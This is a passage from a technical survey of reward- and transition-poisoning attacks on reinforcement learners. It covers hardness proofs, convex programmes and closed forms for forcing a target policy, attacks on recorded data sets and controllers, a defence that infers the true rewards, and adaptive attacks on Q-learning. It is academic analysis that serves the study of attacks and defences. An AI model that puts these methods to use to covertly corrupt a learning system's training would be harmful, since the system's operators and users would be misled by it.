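above the optimum. Here μ_min is the smallest positive occupancy that any deterministic policy gives to any state. To see why, take an optimal solution of the original problem and let π be a best policy under its rewards. In every state that π visits, lower the reward of every other action by ε/μ_min. Any policy that departs from π in those states must take one of the lowered actions in some state that it visits itself. It spends at least a share μ_min of its time there, so it loses at least ε. At most |S| · |A| rewards change by ε/μ_min each, which gives the bound.

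The bound can be loose. With 20 states, four actions, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.01, it is about 89, which may exceed the cost of the attack.

Theorem 5 in the same paper shows that the surrogate is just as hard to approximate. The proof reuses the exact-cover construction with rescaled rewards. In an exact cover, each element belongs to only one of the chosen subsets, so every other allowed action leads to a subset state with a reward of 0. The rescaling makes the loss from taking such an action at least ε, so a single policy outperforms the others by the full margin.

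The surrogate separates the search over policies from the easier calculation of the cost of forcing each candidate. The search is now the hard part, and Banihashem and colleagues use local search for it.

### Target policies that leave some states unvisited

For an ergodic MDP, a convex programme finds the smallest change that forces one target policy. The calculation is more complicated when the target π† never visits some states, because the attacker doesn't need the learner to act in any particular way in those states but must still account for what it could gain by visiting them. Banihashem and colleagues give an approximate method for this case.

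Like Ma and colleagues, they use a convex programme whose variables include the rewards R and the action values Q(s, a), linked by the Bellman equation. Another variable in that equation, V(s), is the value of the best action in state s.

In the states that π† visits, V(s) equals Q(s, π†(s)), and the target action's Q-value must exceed that of every other action a by a margin of ε′(s, a). In the states that π† does not visit, V(s) must be at least as large as every Q(s, a). This inequality keeps the problem convex, whereas requiring V(s) to equal the largest Q(s, a) would make it non-convex. The inequality is safe because overestimating what a learner can earn off the target's path only makes the attack more conservative.

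To guarantee a margin of ε in score against a policy that departs from the target policy π† only in state s, the margin in Q has to be ε divided by that policy's occupancy of s. This occupancy can depend on what the policy does in states that π† never visits. The method therefore uses the smallest occupancy of s, which is always positive, over all policies that take action a in s and follow π† in the other states π† visits.

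By Proposition 3, the resulting attack works, and its cost exceeds the minimum by at most ‖ε′‖₂. The bound holds because lowering the reward of each rival action by ε′(s, a) in a minimum-cost attack gives a feasible solution of the convex programme.

In the two-room example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the target policy of staying in room 1 never visits room 2. A learner that leaves and stays in room 2 has an occupancy of 0.1 in room 1, while one that goes back and forth has about 0.53. Dividing ε by the smaller occupancy gives a margin of 0.1/0.1 = 1 in Q. The optimal attack must meet exactly this margin for a learner that stays in room 2. The margin is stricter than necessary for one that goes back and forth, but the optimal attack happens to satisfy it. The method therefore finds the minimum of about 0.74, although the proposition only guarantees an objective value of at most 1.74.

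### When actions do not affect transitions

The problem becomes easy if every action in a state leads to the next state with the same probabilities. The occupancy μ(s) is then the same for every policy, and the learner only needs to consider the immediate reward. This is roughly true of a shop that recommends products to customers who arrive at random. Banihashem and colleagues note that the hardness result does not apply under this condition, and they give a formula for the surrogate.

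In each state with positive occupancy, the solution forces the allowed action with the highest true reward. Call this action a*. To find the new rewards, solve the following equation for x, where [z]⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

Σ [R̄(s, a) − x]⁺ = x − R̄(s, a*) + ε/μ(s), with the sum over all actions other than a*.

As x rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so there is exactly one solution. The attacker sets the reward of a* to x + ε/μ(s) and lowers any other reward above x to x. Rewards in states with zero occupancy stay as they are.

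For example, take a state with μ(s) = 0.2 and let ε = 0.1, so that the winning action needs a lead of 0.5.

| Action | Allowed | True reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | No | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The equation is (4 − x) + (3 − x) = x − 1 + 0.5, so x = 2.5. The two cuts, 1.5 and 0.5, add up to the increase of 2. This balance holds in general because adding the same amount to every reward in a state does not affect the learner's choice there, so any imbalance could be removed at a lower cost. The cost for this state is √(1.5² + 0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.55.

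Forcing action 4 instead would cost about 3.34. An exchange argument shows why the better allowed action is never more expensive to force. Take any rewards that make action 4 win, and swap the new rewards of actions 3 and 4. Action 3 now wins by the same margin. The squared cost falls by

2 · (true reward of 3 − true reward of 4) · (new reward of 4 − new reward of 3),

where the new rewards are those before the swap. Neither bracket is negative, so the swap cannot raise the cost. The same action also has the highest true score among the allowed ones, so the choice is right for every λ ≥ 0.

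Each state can be solved on its own because no change in one state affects choices in another. But in the exact-cover construction, one subset reward affects three element states and the check state, so a solution must use changes that work for all of them.

### Bounds for other MDPs

When actions do affect transitions, there is no such formula, but Banihashem and colleagues prove bounds on the optimal value of the surrogate. They measure it relative to the learner's best policy π* under the true rewards:

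Φ = cost of the reward change + λ · (true score of π* − true score of the chosen policy).

Theorem 3 uses the *score gap* Δρ, the difference in true score between π* and the best admissible policy:

(λ + (1 − γ)/2) · Δρ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ_min) · Δρ + (ε/μ_min) · √(|S| · |A|).

Theorem 4 uses a gap in Q instead. For an admissible policy, consider how much worse its action is than the best action in each state it visits, measured by the true Q-values of π*, and take the largest difference. The *Q-value gap* ΔQ is the smallest such number over all admissible policies. The bounds are

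(λ · μ_min + (1 − γ)/2) · ΔQ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + √|S|) · ΔQ + (ε/μ_min) · √(|S| · |A|).

The term (1 − γ)/2 appears in both lower bounds because changing each reward by at most c shifts each optimal Q-value by at most c/(1 − γ). An attacker that raises one Q-value and lowers another can therefore close a gap of at most 2c/(1 − γ). For the upper bounds, the attacker raises the reward of each action on the chosen policy's path by that action's gap in Q, which makes the policy as good as π*. The attacker then lowers the rewards of rival actions to create the margin, which accounts for the last term.

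A fast algorithm computes ΔQ even though the number of admissible policies may be exponential. It finds the state whose best allowed action has the largest gap, and records that gap. To check whether a policy could avoid this state, it deletes the state, every action that might lead to it, and any state left without actions. It repeats these steps on the remaining states and actions until it has to delete a possible starting state. The smallest gap recorded is ΔQ.

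With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.01, Φ lies between 1.05 · Δρ and 101 · Δρ + 100 by Theorem 3, and between 0.06 · ΔQ and 6 · ΔQ + 100 by Theorem 4. These ranges are wide, and when the gaps are small, the margin term of 100 makes up most of both upper bounds.

The hard instances in Theorem 1 are of this kind. When the rewards for the allowed actions are positive, which Banihashem and colleagues say one can assume, the learner's best policy is already admissible. Both gaps are then zero, and the attacker changes the rewards only to widen the margin. Before any attack, the forbidden action in each element state is worse by slightly less than ε, so an attacker that accepted a slightly smaller margin could leave the rewards alone. With the rescaled rewards of Theorem 5, the initial margin is ε/(8l), which is too small for that attacker to do nothing. Still, neither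 theorem establishes how hard the problem is for an attacker that accepts slightly less than the full margin.

### Paying an agent within a budget

Relaxing a constraint slightly does help in a problem closely related to Zhang and Parkes's payment problem. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who offers an agent non-negative bonuses totalling at most B, so that the agent's best policy will score well under the principal's own reward function.

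This problem is also NP-hard, by a reduction from the knapsack problem. In the reduction, chance sends the agent to one of several states, and in each state the agent can take or leave one item. The reduction depends on chance, because in a tree without it each policy leads to a single leaf and the principal only has to compare the leaves.

For trees with random transitions, in which each state has only one predecessor, Ben-Porat and colleagues give an algorithm that, with a budget of (1 + α) · B, earns the principal at least as much as the best scheme with a budget of B. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states and 1/α. The algorithm relies on the fact that the smallest bonuses that induce a policy leave the agent exactly as well off in every state as it would be without bonuses. The bonus needed to change the agent's action in a state is therefore the original gap in Q there,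 whatever bonuses the principal offers further down the tree. The algorithm works upwards from the leaves, rounds the bonuses to small units, and splits the budget among the branches.

The problem is also NP-hard for deterministic processes with a finite horizon H, because different paths can lead to the same state. But it is simple to check whether the principal's budget B is enough to induce a given policy, since the agent's own total reward under that policy must be at most B below the agent's best. For each state, the algorithm for this case keeps a list of achievable pairs of agent reward and principal reward, and drops any pair that another pair beats on both. If all rewards are multiples of a small unit, the algorithm finds the exact optimum, but takes longer as the unit shrinks. Otherwise, it rounds to units of size u, needs up to H · u of extra budget, and comes within H · u of the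 best result. With five steps and units of 0.01, the extra budget and the gap from the best result are each at most 0.05.

These algorithms do not contradict Theorem 1, because its hard instances combine random transitions with shared successor states and so are neither deterministic nor trees. The two results also allow different kinds of approximation. Ben-Porat and colleagues let the principal exceed its budget slightly, whereas an attack in Theorem 1 must achieve the full margin and only its cost may be worse than optimal.

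### Committing to a strategy in a stochastic game

A stochastic game extends an MDP to several players, whose joint actions determine the rewards and the next state. If one of two players, the leader, announces its strategy in advance and the other, the follower, plays a best response, the announced strategy determines the MDP that the follower faces, much as an attacker changes a learner's MDP by tampering with its environment. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) proves that finding the best strategy to announce is NP-hard in most of the versions studied. In a two-player game with a single round, by contrast, linear programming finds the best strategy to announce in polynomial time.

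Their main reduction uses the same kind of shared state as the exact-cover proof. It starts from 3SAT, which asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has three conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₂ is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The game moves at random to a state for one of the clauses, and may move from there to a state for one of its variables. The leader's announced action in the variable's state determines whether the variable is true or false. If the leader's strategy depends only on the current state, each variable must have the same value for every clause. The leader can then get the maximum reward of 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

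The proof fails if the leader can remember which clause the game came from, because it could then make a variable true for one clause and false for another. For a fixed memory length, Letchford and colleagues insert enough empty states for the leader to forget the clause. For unlimited memory, they use a knapsack reduction, which applies when the leader cannot signal its future actions to the follower. They leave open the complexity of the case with both unlimited memory and signals, but give an approximate algorithm for it.

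Exact methods for such games therefore tend to use integer programming, which can take exponential time. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) gives a mixed-integer non-linear programme for the leader's problem and a mixed-integer linear programme that approximates it. When the leader can also promise payments that depend on the outcome, *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) gives efficient algorithms for some one-shot games and shows that the problem is NP-hard for others.

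The difficulty disappears for an attacker whose victim no longer learns. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers a victim that follows a fixed policy while an attacker may change the state or the victim's observation, action or reward. Because the attack does not change the policy, there is no lower-level problem to solve. The victim and its environment together form a larger MDP in which the attacker's manipulations are the actions. If the rewards take finitely many values, the attacker can find an optimal attack in polynomial time with ordinary planning methods. The victim has the harder task of choosing a policy that does well against the attacker's best response. This is again a commitment problem, and the paper shows that it is NP-hard even to approximate when the attacker can tamper with observations.

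## Forcing one policy through rewards, an exact convex programme

An attacker that has chosen a single target policy π† does not need to search over admissible policies. The lower level of its bilevel problem also disappears, because the learner's policy is no longer an unknown.

The linear inequalities given earlier remain. They require π† to beat each of the other |A|^|S| − 1 deterministic policies by a margin ε. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that almost all of these inequalities are redundant in an ergodic MDP.

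### Why neighbour policies are enough

Their lemma is that a policy beats every other deterministic policy by at least ε exactly when it beats each of its neighbour policies by at least ε. A policy has |S| · (|A| − 1) neighbours, or 150 with fifty states and four actions.

One direction is obvious, since the neighbours are among the other policies. The other direction uses an identity that compares two policies state by state. For the average-reward score, let Q^π(s, a) be the expected total of (reward − ρ(π)) over all steps when the learner takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. For any two policies π and π′,

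ρ(π) − ρ(π′) = Σₛ μ(s | π′) · [Q^π(s, π(s)) − Q^π(s, π′(s))].

So π′ performs worse than π by the sum of what its actions lose in each state, weighted by the time π′ spends there. If the policies differ in only one state, only that state's term can be non-zero.

1. Suppose that π† beats every neighbour. By the identity, each of its actions has a higher Q-value than any alternative in the same state. Any other policy therefore loses something in every state where it differs from π†, and ergodicity ensures that it visits those states. So π† is the only best policy.
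2. Take a policy π that differs from π† in k > 1 states. Since π† has the higher score, the identity with the roles swapped gives at least one state where the target's action has a higher Q^π than the action π takes.
3. Replace the action of π in that state by the target's action. The score rises, and the new policy differs from π† in only k − 1 states.
4. Repeat until only one difference is left. The result is a neighbour of π† that scores at least as much as π did. The neighbour is at least ε below π†, so π is too.

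The lemma also holds for the discounted score. In their extended version, Rakhsha and colleagues subtract the score from each reward in the discounted case too, so that the same equations for Q cover both cases.

### The programme, its bounds and a closed form

Write π†{s; a} for the neighbour policy that takes action a in state s and follows π† everywhere else. The attacker's problem is now

minimise ‖R − R̄‖ₚ over R, subject to ρ(π†, R) ≥ ρ(π†{s; a}, R) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π†(s).

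The attacker first computes the occupancies of the target and its neighbours by solving one system of linear equations per policy. These occupancies are the coefficients of the constraints. The norm is convex for every p ≥ 1, so the problem is a convex programme, and a standard solver finds a global optimum. For p = 1 and p = ∞, one can rewrite it as a linear programme. An attacker that changes transition probabilities instead of rewards does not get a convex programme this way.

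Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the programme always has a solution if the rewards can take any value. They do so with a simple attack that leaves the rewards for the target's own actions alone. For every other action, define

χ(s, a) = max{0, [ρ(π†{s; a}, R̄) − ρ(π†, R̄) + ε] / μ(s | π†{s; a})},

and set χ(s, a) = 0 for the target's actions. The attacker replaces each reward R̄(s, a) by R̄(s, a) − χ(s, a).

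A neighbour policy takes only one action that the target does not, so if the rewards for the target's actions stay fixed, each constraint contains a single unknown, the reward for that action. Cutting this reward by x lowers the neighbour's score by x times the neighbour's occupancy of the state, and χ(s, a) is the smallest cut that puts the neighbour ε below the target. No cut affects any other constraint, so for every p this is the best attack that leaves the rewards for the target's actions unchanged. It is also the version suited to attacking a learner still in training.

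An attacker that may also change the target's rewards can only do better, so the optimal cost is at most ‖χ‖ₚ. Rakhsha and colleagues prove a lower bound as well:

(α/2) · ‖χ‖_∞ ≤ optimal cost ≤ ‖χ‖ₚ.

α measures how much the next-state distributions of different state-action pairs overlap. The overlap of two pairs is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities, and α is the smallest overlap between any two pairs. The lower bound holds because a reward change has limited influence on the learner's comparison of two actions. The random futures that follow two actions can be coupled so that they merge at each step with probability at least α, and their rewards are the same once they merge. If no reward changes by more than c, the difference between two Q-values therefore changes by at most 2c/α, and the attacker has to change one such difference by the largest χ.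 The quantity 1 − γ plays the same role in the discounted bounds of the previous section.

When transitions are deterministic and two actions lead to different states, α is zero, so the lower bound is uninformative. When α is positive, the two bounds together imply that the simple attack changes the rewards by at most 2/α times as much as an optimal attack does, measured in the maximum norm.

### A two-state example

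A small example has two states, s0 and s1, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Each action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The reward is 0 in s0 and 1 in s1, whichever action the learner takes, and the learner maximises its average reward. The attacker wants to force the worst policy, which is to stay in s0 and switch in s1, with a margin of ε = 0.1.

Under the target policy, the learner is in s1 only 10% of the time, so the target scores 0.1. Each of its two neighbours spends half of its time in each state and scores 0.5. The closed form therefore gives

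χ = (0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1) / 0.5 = 1

for both non-target actions. The attacker lowers the reward for switching in s0 from 0 to −1 and the reward for staying in s1 from 1 to 0. By also changing the target's rewards, it can halve the largest change. The cheapest attacks for the three usual norms are:

| Rewards | Stay in s0 | Switch in s0 | Stay in s1 | Switch in s1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
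| Closed form | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (p = ∞), 1.41 (p = 2), 2 (p = 1) |
| Cheapest, p = ∞ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheapest, p = 2 | 0.55 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 1.06 | 0.78 |
| Cheapest, p = 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 1.11 |

The scores of all four deterministic policies show the lemma at work:

| In s0 | In s1 | True score | After the closed-form attack | After the cheapest p = ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
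| Stay | Switch (target) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Switch | Switch | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stay | Stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch | Stay | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The programme has no constraint for the last policy, which is the best under the true rewards. Forcing the target's two neighbours to be 0.1 below the target also puts the last policy 0.2 below the target.

One constraint proves that 0.5 is the minimum in the maximum norm. The target trails the policy that always stays by 0.4 and has to lead it by 0.1, so the attacker must move the gap between them by 0.5. The gap equals 0.4 times the reward for staying in s0, plus 0.1 times the reward for switching in s1, minus 0.5 times the reward for staying in s1. The absolute values of these weights add up to 1, so if no reward changes by more than c, the gap moves by at most c, and c must therefore be at least 0.5.

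In this example α = 0.2, so the general bounds put the cost in the maximum norm between 0.1 and 1. This range is wide, but the attacker can compute it without solving the programme.

Suppose instead that the rewards have to stay between 0 and 1. These limits are also linear constraints, so the programme remains convex, but it may have no solution. The attacker gets the largest margin by giving a reward of 1 for the target's actions and 0 for the others. The target then scores 1 and each neighbour 0.5, so no attack within these limits achieves a margin above 0.5.

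### Editing a recorded data set

The data-set attack of Ma and colleagues is a similar convex programme. Its linear constraints, given earlier, require a margin of ε in Q in every state. Every state-action pair must appear in the data at least once, because otherwise the learner has no estimate for it.

Ma and colleagues prove feasibility by working backwards from Q-values to rewards. Every table of Q-values determines exactly one reward function, because the Bellman equation gives each reward as the Q-value minus γ times the expected best Q-value in the next state. The attacker can therefore choose Q-values of, say, ε for the target policy's actions and 0 for all others, and produce them with rewards of (1 − γ)ε for the target policy's actions and −γε for the rest.

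The same correspondence leads to bounds on the cost. Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target's action falls short of the required lead over the best alternative in Q, computed from the original data. Let T be the number of entries, and n the smallest number of entries for any pair. Then

½ · (1 − γ) · Δ · n^(1/p) ≤ optimal cost ≤ ½ · (1 + γ) · Δ · T^(1/p).

For the upper bound, the attacker raises every target Q-value by Δ/2, lowers every other Q-value by Δ/2, and computes the rewards that produce these values. The lower bound holds because some Q-value must change by at least Δ/2, which requires a change of at least (1 − γ)Δ/2 in some estimated reward. In the earlier example with two states and four entries, staying led moving by 1 and the required margin was 1, so Δ = 2. The optimal cost is 2, between the bounds of 0.1 and 3.8.

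Ma and colleagues use that example to compare their attack with *reward shaping*, a technique that adds rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Their shaped rewards are 0 for staying and −1 for moving, while the attack gives 0 for staying and 1 for moving. Both differ from the original rewards by 1 in every entry, a Euclidean distance of 2. But the learner with shaped rewards still learns to stay, and finds the correct Q-values after one round of its planning algorithm instead of many. So the size of a change to the rewards is a poor guide to its effect on the policy.

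Their other tests on finite MDPs use two grid worlds, with one recorded entry per state-action pair and a margin of 0.1. In the first, an ordinary step costs 1, a step onto a penalty cell costs 10, and reaching the goal earns 2. The attacker wants the learner to take a short cut through two penalty cells. In the second, the learner can choose between a near goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 2, and the attacker wants it to go to the distant one, which isn't worth the extra steps. Both attacks succeeded:

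| Task | Cost, p = 2 | Norm of original rewards, p = 2 | Cost, p = 1 | Norm of original rewards, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut through penalties | 2.64 | 21.61 | 3.27 | 105 |
| Distant goal | 0.38 | 11.09 | 1.05 | 121 |

The p = 1 attacks change few entries, which Ma and colleagues consider easier to carry out and harder to detect. In the distant-goal task, the attacker changes 12 of 124 rewards. In the short-cut task, the attacker changes only one, raising the reward for going "up" after reaching the goal from 0 to 3.27. The learner stays at the goal for ever in this model and can collect that reward at every step, so the extra reward from arriving early outweighs the two penalties.

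That attack depends on how the task represents the end of an episode. If an episode stopped at the goal, there would be no later reward to raise, and the attacker would have to change rewards along the route. Comparing the attack with the norm of all the original rewards also makes it look less conspicuous than it may be. Even the p = 2 attack raises one reward at the goal by 2.14, more than the learner earns for getting there, and an inspector who checks individual rewards could notice it.

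### Attacking a controller

Ma and colleagues extend the method to a learner with infinitely many states, the *linear-quadratic regulator*, a standard controller for physical systems. Its state s and action a are vectors, the next state is As + Ba plus random noise, and the controller minimises the discounted sum of the loss

½ sᵀMs + qᵀs + ½ aᵀWa + c.

The learner estimates the matrices A and B from the recorded transitions, and M, W, q and c from the recorded rewards, which are the negatives of the losses. The best policy for such a problem is always linear, a = Ks + k. The attacker therefore has to choose a linear target, but some linear policies are not optimal for any loss. Ma and colleagues therefore have the attacker pick a loss function of its own and use the best policy for that loss as the target.

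For a controller, the counterpart of the Bellman equation is the Riccati equation, which determines a matrix X that describes future losses. In its usual form it contains a matrix inverse, so it is far from linear. But the attacker knows which matrix K† it wants, and with K† written in, the conditions become

(W + γBᵀXB) · K† = −γBᵀXA and X = M + γAᵀX(A + BK†).

Both are linear in the unknowns X, W and M, because editing rewards does not change A and B. The conditions for k are linear too.

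The learner's estimation step is harder to remove than for a finite MDP, because fitting the data is itself a constrained optimisation problem. To keep the control problem well behaved, the learner accepts only estimates in which M is positive semidefinite (so the quadratic loss is never negative) and W is bounded away from zero. Ma and colleagues move these constraints from the learner's problem to the attacker's, which makes the whole problem convex but also stricter. In their example, a learner that minimises (x + 3)² over x ≥ 0 picks x = 0. After the change, x has to minimise (x + 3)² over all numbers, which gives −3, and also has to be non-negative, so no x satisfies both conditions.

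This cannot happen with the targets described above. The attacker can always replace the recorded rewards with those its own loss function would have produced, and the learner's unconstrained fit then satisfies the constraints. But the solver guarantees a global optimum only for the stricter problem, so an attack that changes the rewards less may still work on the real learner.

In their test, the controller steers a simulated vehicle in a plane by applying a force. It learns from 400 recorded steps, and without an attack it drives the vehicle from the point (1, 1) to the origin. The attacker wants the vehicle to stop near (0, 1) instead. With p = 2, the change to the rewards had a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, and the learned policy matched the target to every digit reported. With p = 1, changing 10 of the 400 rewards was enough. The target was undemanding,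 though, because its matrix K is almost the same as the original controller's and only the constant term k differs much. The attack therefore moved the vehicle's destination while barely changing how the controller reacts to position and speed.

### A learner that works backwards

A learner that knows which programme the attacker solves can use the tampered rewards to infer something about the true ones. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* develops this idea for the p = 2 attack on an ergodic MDP.

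The learner sees the poisoned rewards R̂ and can compute the target, since π† is the only best policy under R̂. With p = 2, the attacker has moved the true rewards to the nearest point of a convex set whose flat sides are the neighbour constraints. The true rewards must therefore lie straight out from R̂, in a direction perpendicular to one of the sides that R̂ touches or in a combination of such directions. Let ψ(π) be the list of state-action occupancies of π, so that its score is the inner product ψ(π) · R. The possible true reward functions are exactly

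R = R̂ + Σ c(s, a) · [ψ(π†{s; a}) − ψ(π†)],

where the sum runs over the neighbours that score exactly ε below the target under R̂, and the coefficients c(s, a) can be any non-negative numbers.

The learner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case score over this set. Since the coefficients have no upper limit, a policy's worst-case score is minus infinity if its occupancies have a negative inner product with any of the bracketed differences. From the remaining policies, the learner picks the one with the highest score under R̂. This linear programme in the occupancies always has a solution, which may be a stochastic policy. The chosen policy's true score is never lower than its score under R̂, so the learner can compute a guaranteed minimum for its true score from the poisoned rewards alone.

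In the two-state example, both neighbours score exactly 0.1 below the target after the p = 2 attack. The linear programme makes all four state-action pairs equally frequent, so the learner picks "stay" or "switch" with equal probability in each state. Its true score is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a learner that trusts the poisoned rewards and 0.9 for one that knows the true rewards.

No policy has a better guarantee here, because the possible true rewards include some under which every policy scores 0.5 (about 0.44 and −0.05 for staying and switching in s0, and 0.56 and 1.05 in s1). In *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) prove a general result for the average-reward score: the best worst-case score equals the best score available to a learner who knows the true rewards, minimised over the possible true rewards. For finite ergodic MDPs,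 this also follows from Sion's minimax theorem, because the score is linear in the occupancies and in the rewards. Zeng and colleagues' new contribution is to extend the result to policies represented by a neural network, provided its first layer has more than twice as many units as there are states.

A defence with a good worst case doesn't always improve on the target policy. When actions have little effect on transitions, there is an upper bound on how far the defence's true score falls short of the best. If actions have no effect on transitions, the bound is roughly half the target's shortfall, plus the score the defence gives up under the poisoned rewards. But in some MDPs, the defence does worse than the target by an arbitrarily large amount for some of the possible true rewards.

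The learner also needs some information about ε, the attacker's margin, to decide which neighbours the attacker pushed down, but an upper limit is enough. If the attack changed the rewards and ε is within the limit, the smallest gap between the target and a neighbour under R̂ equals ε, and the learner finds the same policy as if it had known ε. If the limit is too low, the learner concludes that nobody has tampered with the rewards and adopts the target policy. In simulations on a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid world, the defence clearly outscored the target policy whenever the limit was at least ε.

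A learner with a very high limit will also treat genuine rewards as possibly altered, because any rewards with a unique best policy could have come from an attack with some margin. If the rewards in the p = 2 row of the table had been the true ones, the defence would have scored 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the best policy.

An attacker that expects the defence can exploit a low limit on the margin by exceeding it. In the two-state example, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the cost of the p = 2 attack from 0.78 to 0.94. A learner that allows for margins of at most 0.1 then follows the target policy, as it would with no defence. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* leaves this game between attacker and learner for future work.

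The inference is also valid only if the attacker solved the assumed programme exactly. If the attacker used the closed form instead, the learner would rule out the true rewards in the two-state example and the guarantee would no longer apply, although the learner would happen to choose the same random policy. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack reduced the defence's advantage more than noise added before it, because the learner could no longer tell which neighbours were exactly ε below the target. A looser test for this gap helped when the rewards were noisy but could lower the score when they were not.

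The learner may, however, know more than the defence assumes. Suppose that in the two-state example it knows that true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Only the true reward function satisfies this, so the learner can undo the attack completely and score 0.9. Only one candidate remains because the true rewards in the example are at the ends of that range, but in general any such limit rules out some candidates.

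## Other cases that can and cannot be solved

The convex programme for forcing a single policy assumes that the attacker changes only rewards, can change them by any amount, and faces a learner that plans exactly in a small, known MDP. Without one of these assumptions, the attack may become impossible or hard to compute, although in one case it becomes easier.

### Changing transitions instead of rewards

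If the attacker changes transition probabilities, it is still enough for the target policy to beat its neighbour policies by ε. But the occupancies are now unknowns too, and for each policy π they have to satisfy

μ(s) = Σ P(s′, π(s′), s) · μ(s′) for every state s, with the sum over s′.

These constraints are quadratic, so the problem is generally not convex. Rakhsha and colleagues also require every transition probability to stay at or above δ times its original value, for some δ > 0. This keeps the MDP ergodic, so the average-reward score is continuous and an optimal attack exists whenever some attack succeeds.

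An attacker that can change only the transitions sometimes cannot succeed. If all rewards are equal, every policy has the same score whatever the transitions are, and if no two rewards differ by at least ε, the target policy cannot beat the others by ε. An attacker that can also change the rewards can always succeed by changing only those. Rakhsha and colleagues allow both kinds of change in the extended version of their paper.

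The problem becomes convex again if the attacker leaves the transitions of the target's own actions unchanged. Let V(s) be the expected total of (reward − ρ(π†)) when the learner starts in s and follows the target, and let T(s′, s) be the expected number of steps the target policy needs to get from s′ to s. Neither depends on the attack. A neighbour that takes action a in state s returns to s after 1 + Σ P(s, a, s′) · T(s′, s) steps on average, and its occupancy of s is 1 divided by this number. With the identity from the previous section, the requirement that the target beat this neighbour by ε becomes

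V(s) − R(s, a) + ρ(π†) − Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ≥ ε · [1 + Σ P(s, a, s′) · T(s′, s)].

The only unknowns are the probabilities for the pair (s, a), and the inequality is linear in them. The attack therefore splits into |S| · (|A| − 1) separate convex problems, each with |S| variables. With 50 states and 4 actions, there are 150 problems with 50 variables each.

To show when this restricted attack is possible, Rakhsha and colleagues construct one that redirects the other actions towards the state with the lowest V. It works if every action that needs changing satisfies

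R(s, π†(s)) − R(s, a) + B(s) − V_min − δ · (V_max − V_min) ≥ ε · (1 + D),

where B(s) is the expected V of the next state under the target's action and D is the longest expected travel time between two states under the target policy.

In the two-state example of the previous section, the target stays in s0, switches in s1 and scores 0.1. V is 1 higher in s1 than in s0, both actions earn the same reward, and D is 10, so the condition becomes 0.1 − δ ≥ 11ε. It therefore guarantees a margin of at most about 0.009. No attack of this kind can achieve a larger margin. Even if staying in s1 always failed, the neighbour that tries to stay there would score 1/11 ≈ 0.091, because the target's own action in s0 still leads to s1 one time in ten.

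An attacker that can also change the target's transitions can reach a margin of 0.1 by lowering the success probability of every action from 0.9 to 0.4. The target then scores 0.6 and both neighbours score 0.5. Forbidding changes to the target's transitions makes the attack easy to compute but can also make it impossible. For the unrestricted problem, Rakhsha and colleagues use a heuristic that perturbs the transitions at random in ways that raise the target's score, then solves the convex version from each starting point.

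### A learner still in training

For an attack on a low-regret learner, the earlier bound is that the learner's action differs from the target's at no more than (μ_max/ε) · (expected regret + 2v) steps in expectation. This bound follows from the same identity between scores. If the target's score exceeds each neighbour's by at least ε, each deviation lowers the learner's expected reward by at least ε/μ_max. These losses add up to the expected regret, apart from a term for the first and last states that is at most 2v.

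In the two-state example, both neighbours spend half their time in the state where they differ from the target, so each deviation adds at least 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to the learner's regret, up to a total offset of 2v = 1.8. If the learner's expected regret after a million steps is 1,000, it deviates at most about (1,000 + 1.8)/0.2 = 5,009 times on average.

The closed-form attack changes only the rewards for non-target actions, by 1 each, so the expected total change over the million steps is at most about 5,009. The smallest attack in the maximum norm changes each reward by only 0.5, but it also changes the rewards for the target's actions. It therefore changes a reward at every step, for a total of 500,000, and the total keeps growing after the learner has adopted the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues prove similar bounds for transition attacks that leave the target's transitions unchanged.

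These attacks fix one tampered MDP in advance and ignore how the learner works. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that watches the learner's internal state. The learner uses Q-learning with a table of Q-values. After each step, it moves the entry for the action just taken towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a fixed probability it picks an action at random. The attacker can add any amount between −Δ and Δ to each reward, and tries to minimise the number of steps at which the target's actions do not have the highest entries in the table.

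Whether this is possible depends on Δ. Let g be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target's action falls short of the best action in true Q-value. Zhang and colleagues prove two thresholds, assuming that the learner's step sizes shrink at a suitable rate:

- If Δ < (1 − γ) · g/2, every attack fails in the long run. By the bound on Q-values used earlier, such changes are too small to reverse the order of the two actions in the state with the largest gap.
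- If Δ > (1 + γ) · g/2, a fixed change to the rewards succeeds. The attacker raises the target's Q-values by Δ/(1 + γ), lowers the others by as much, and works backwards to the rewards that produce them.

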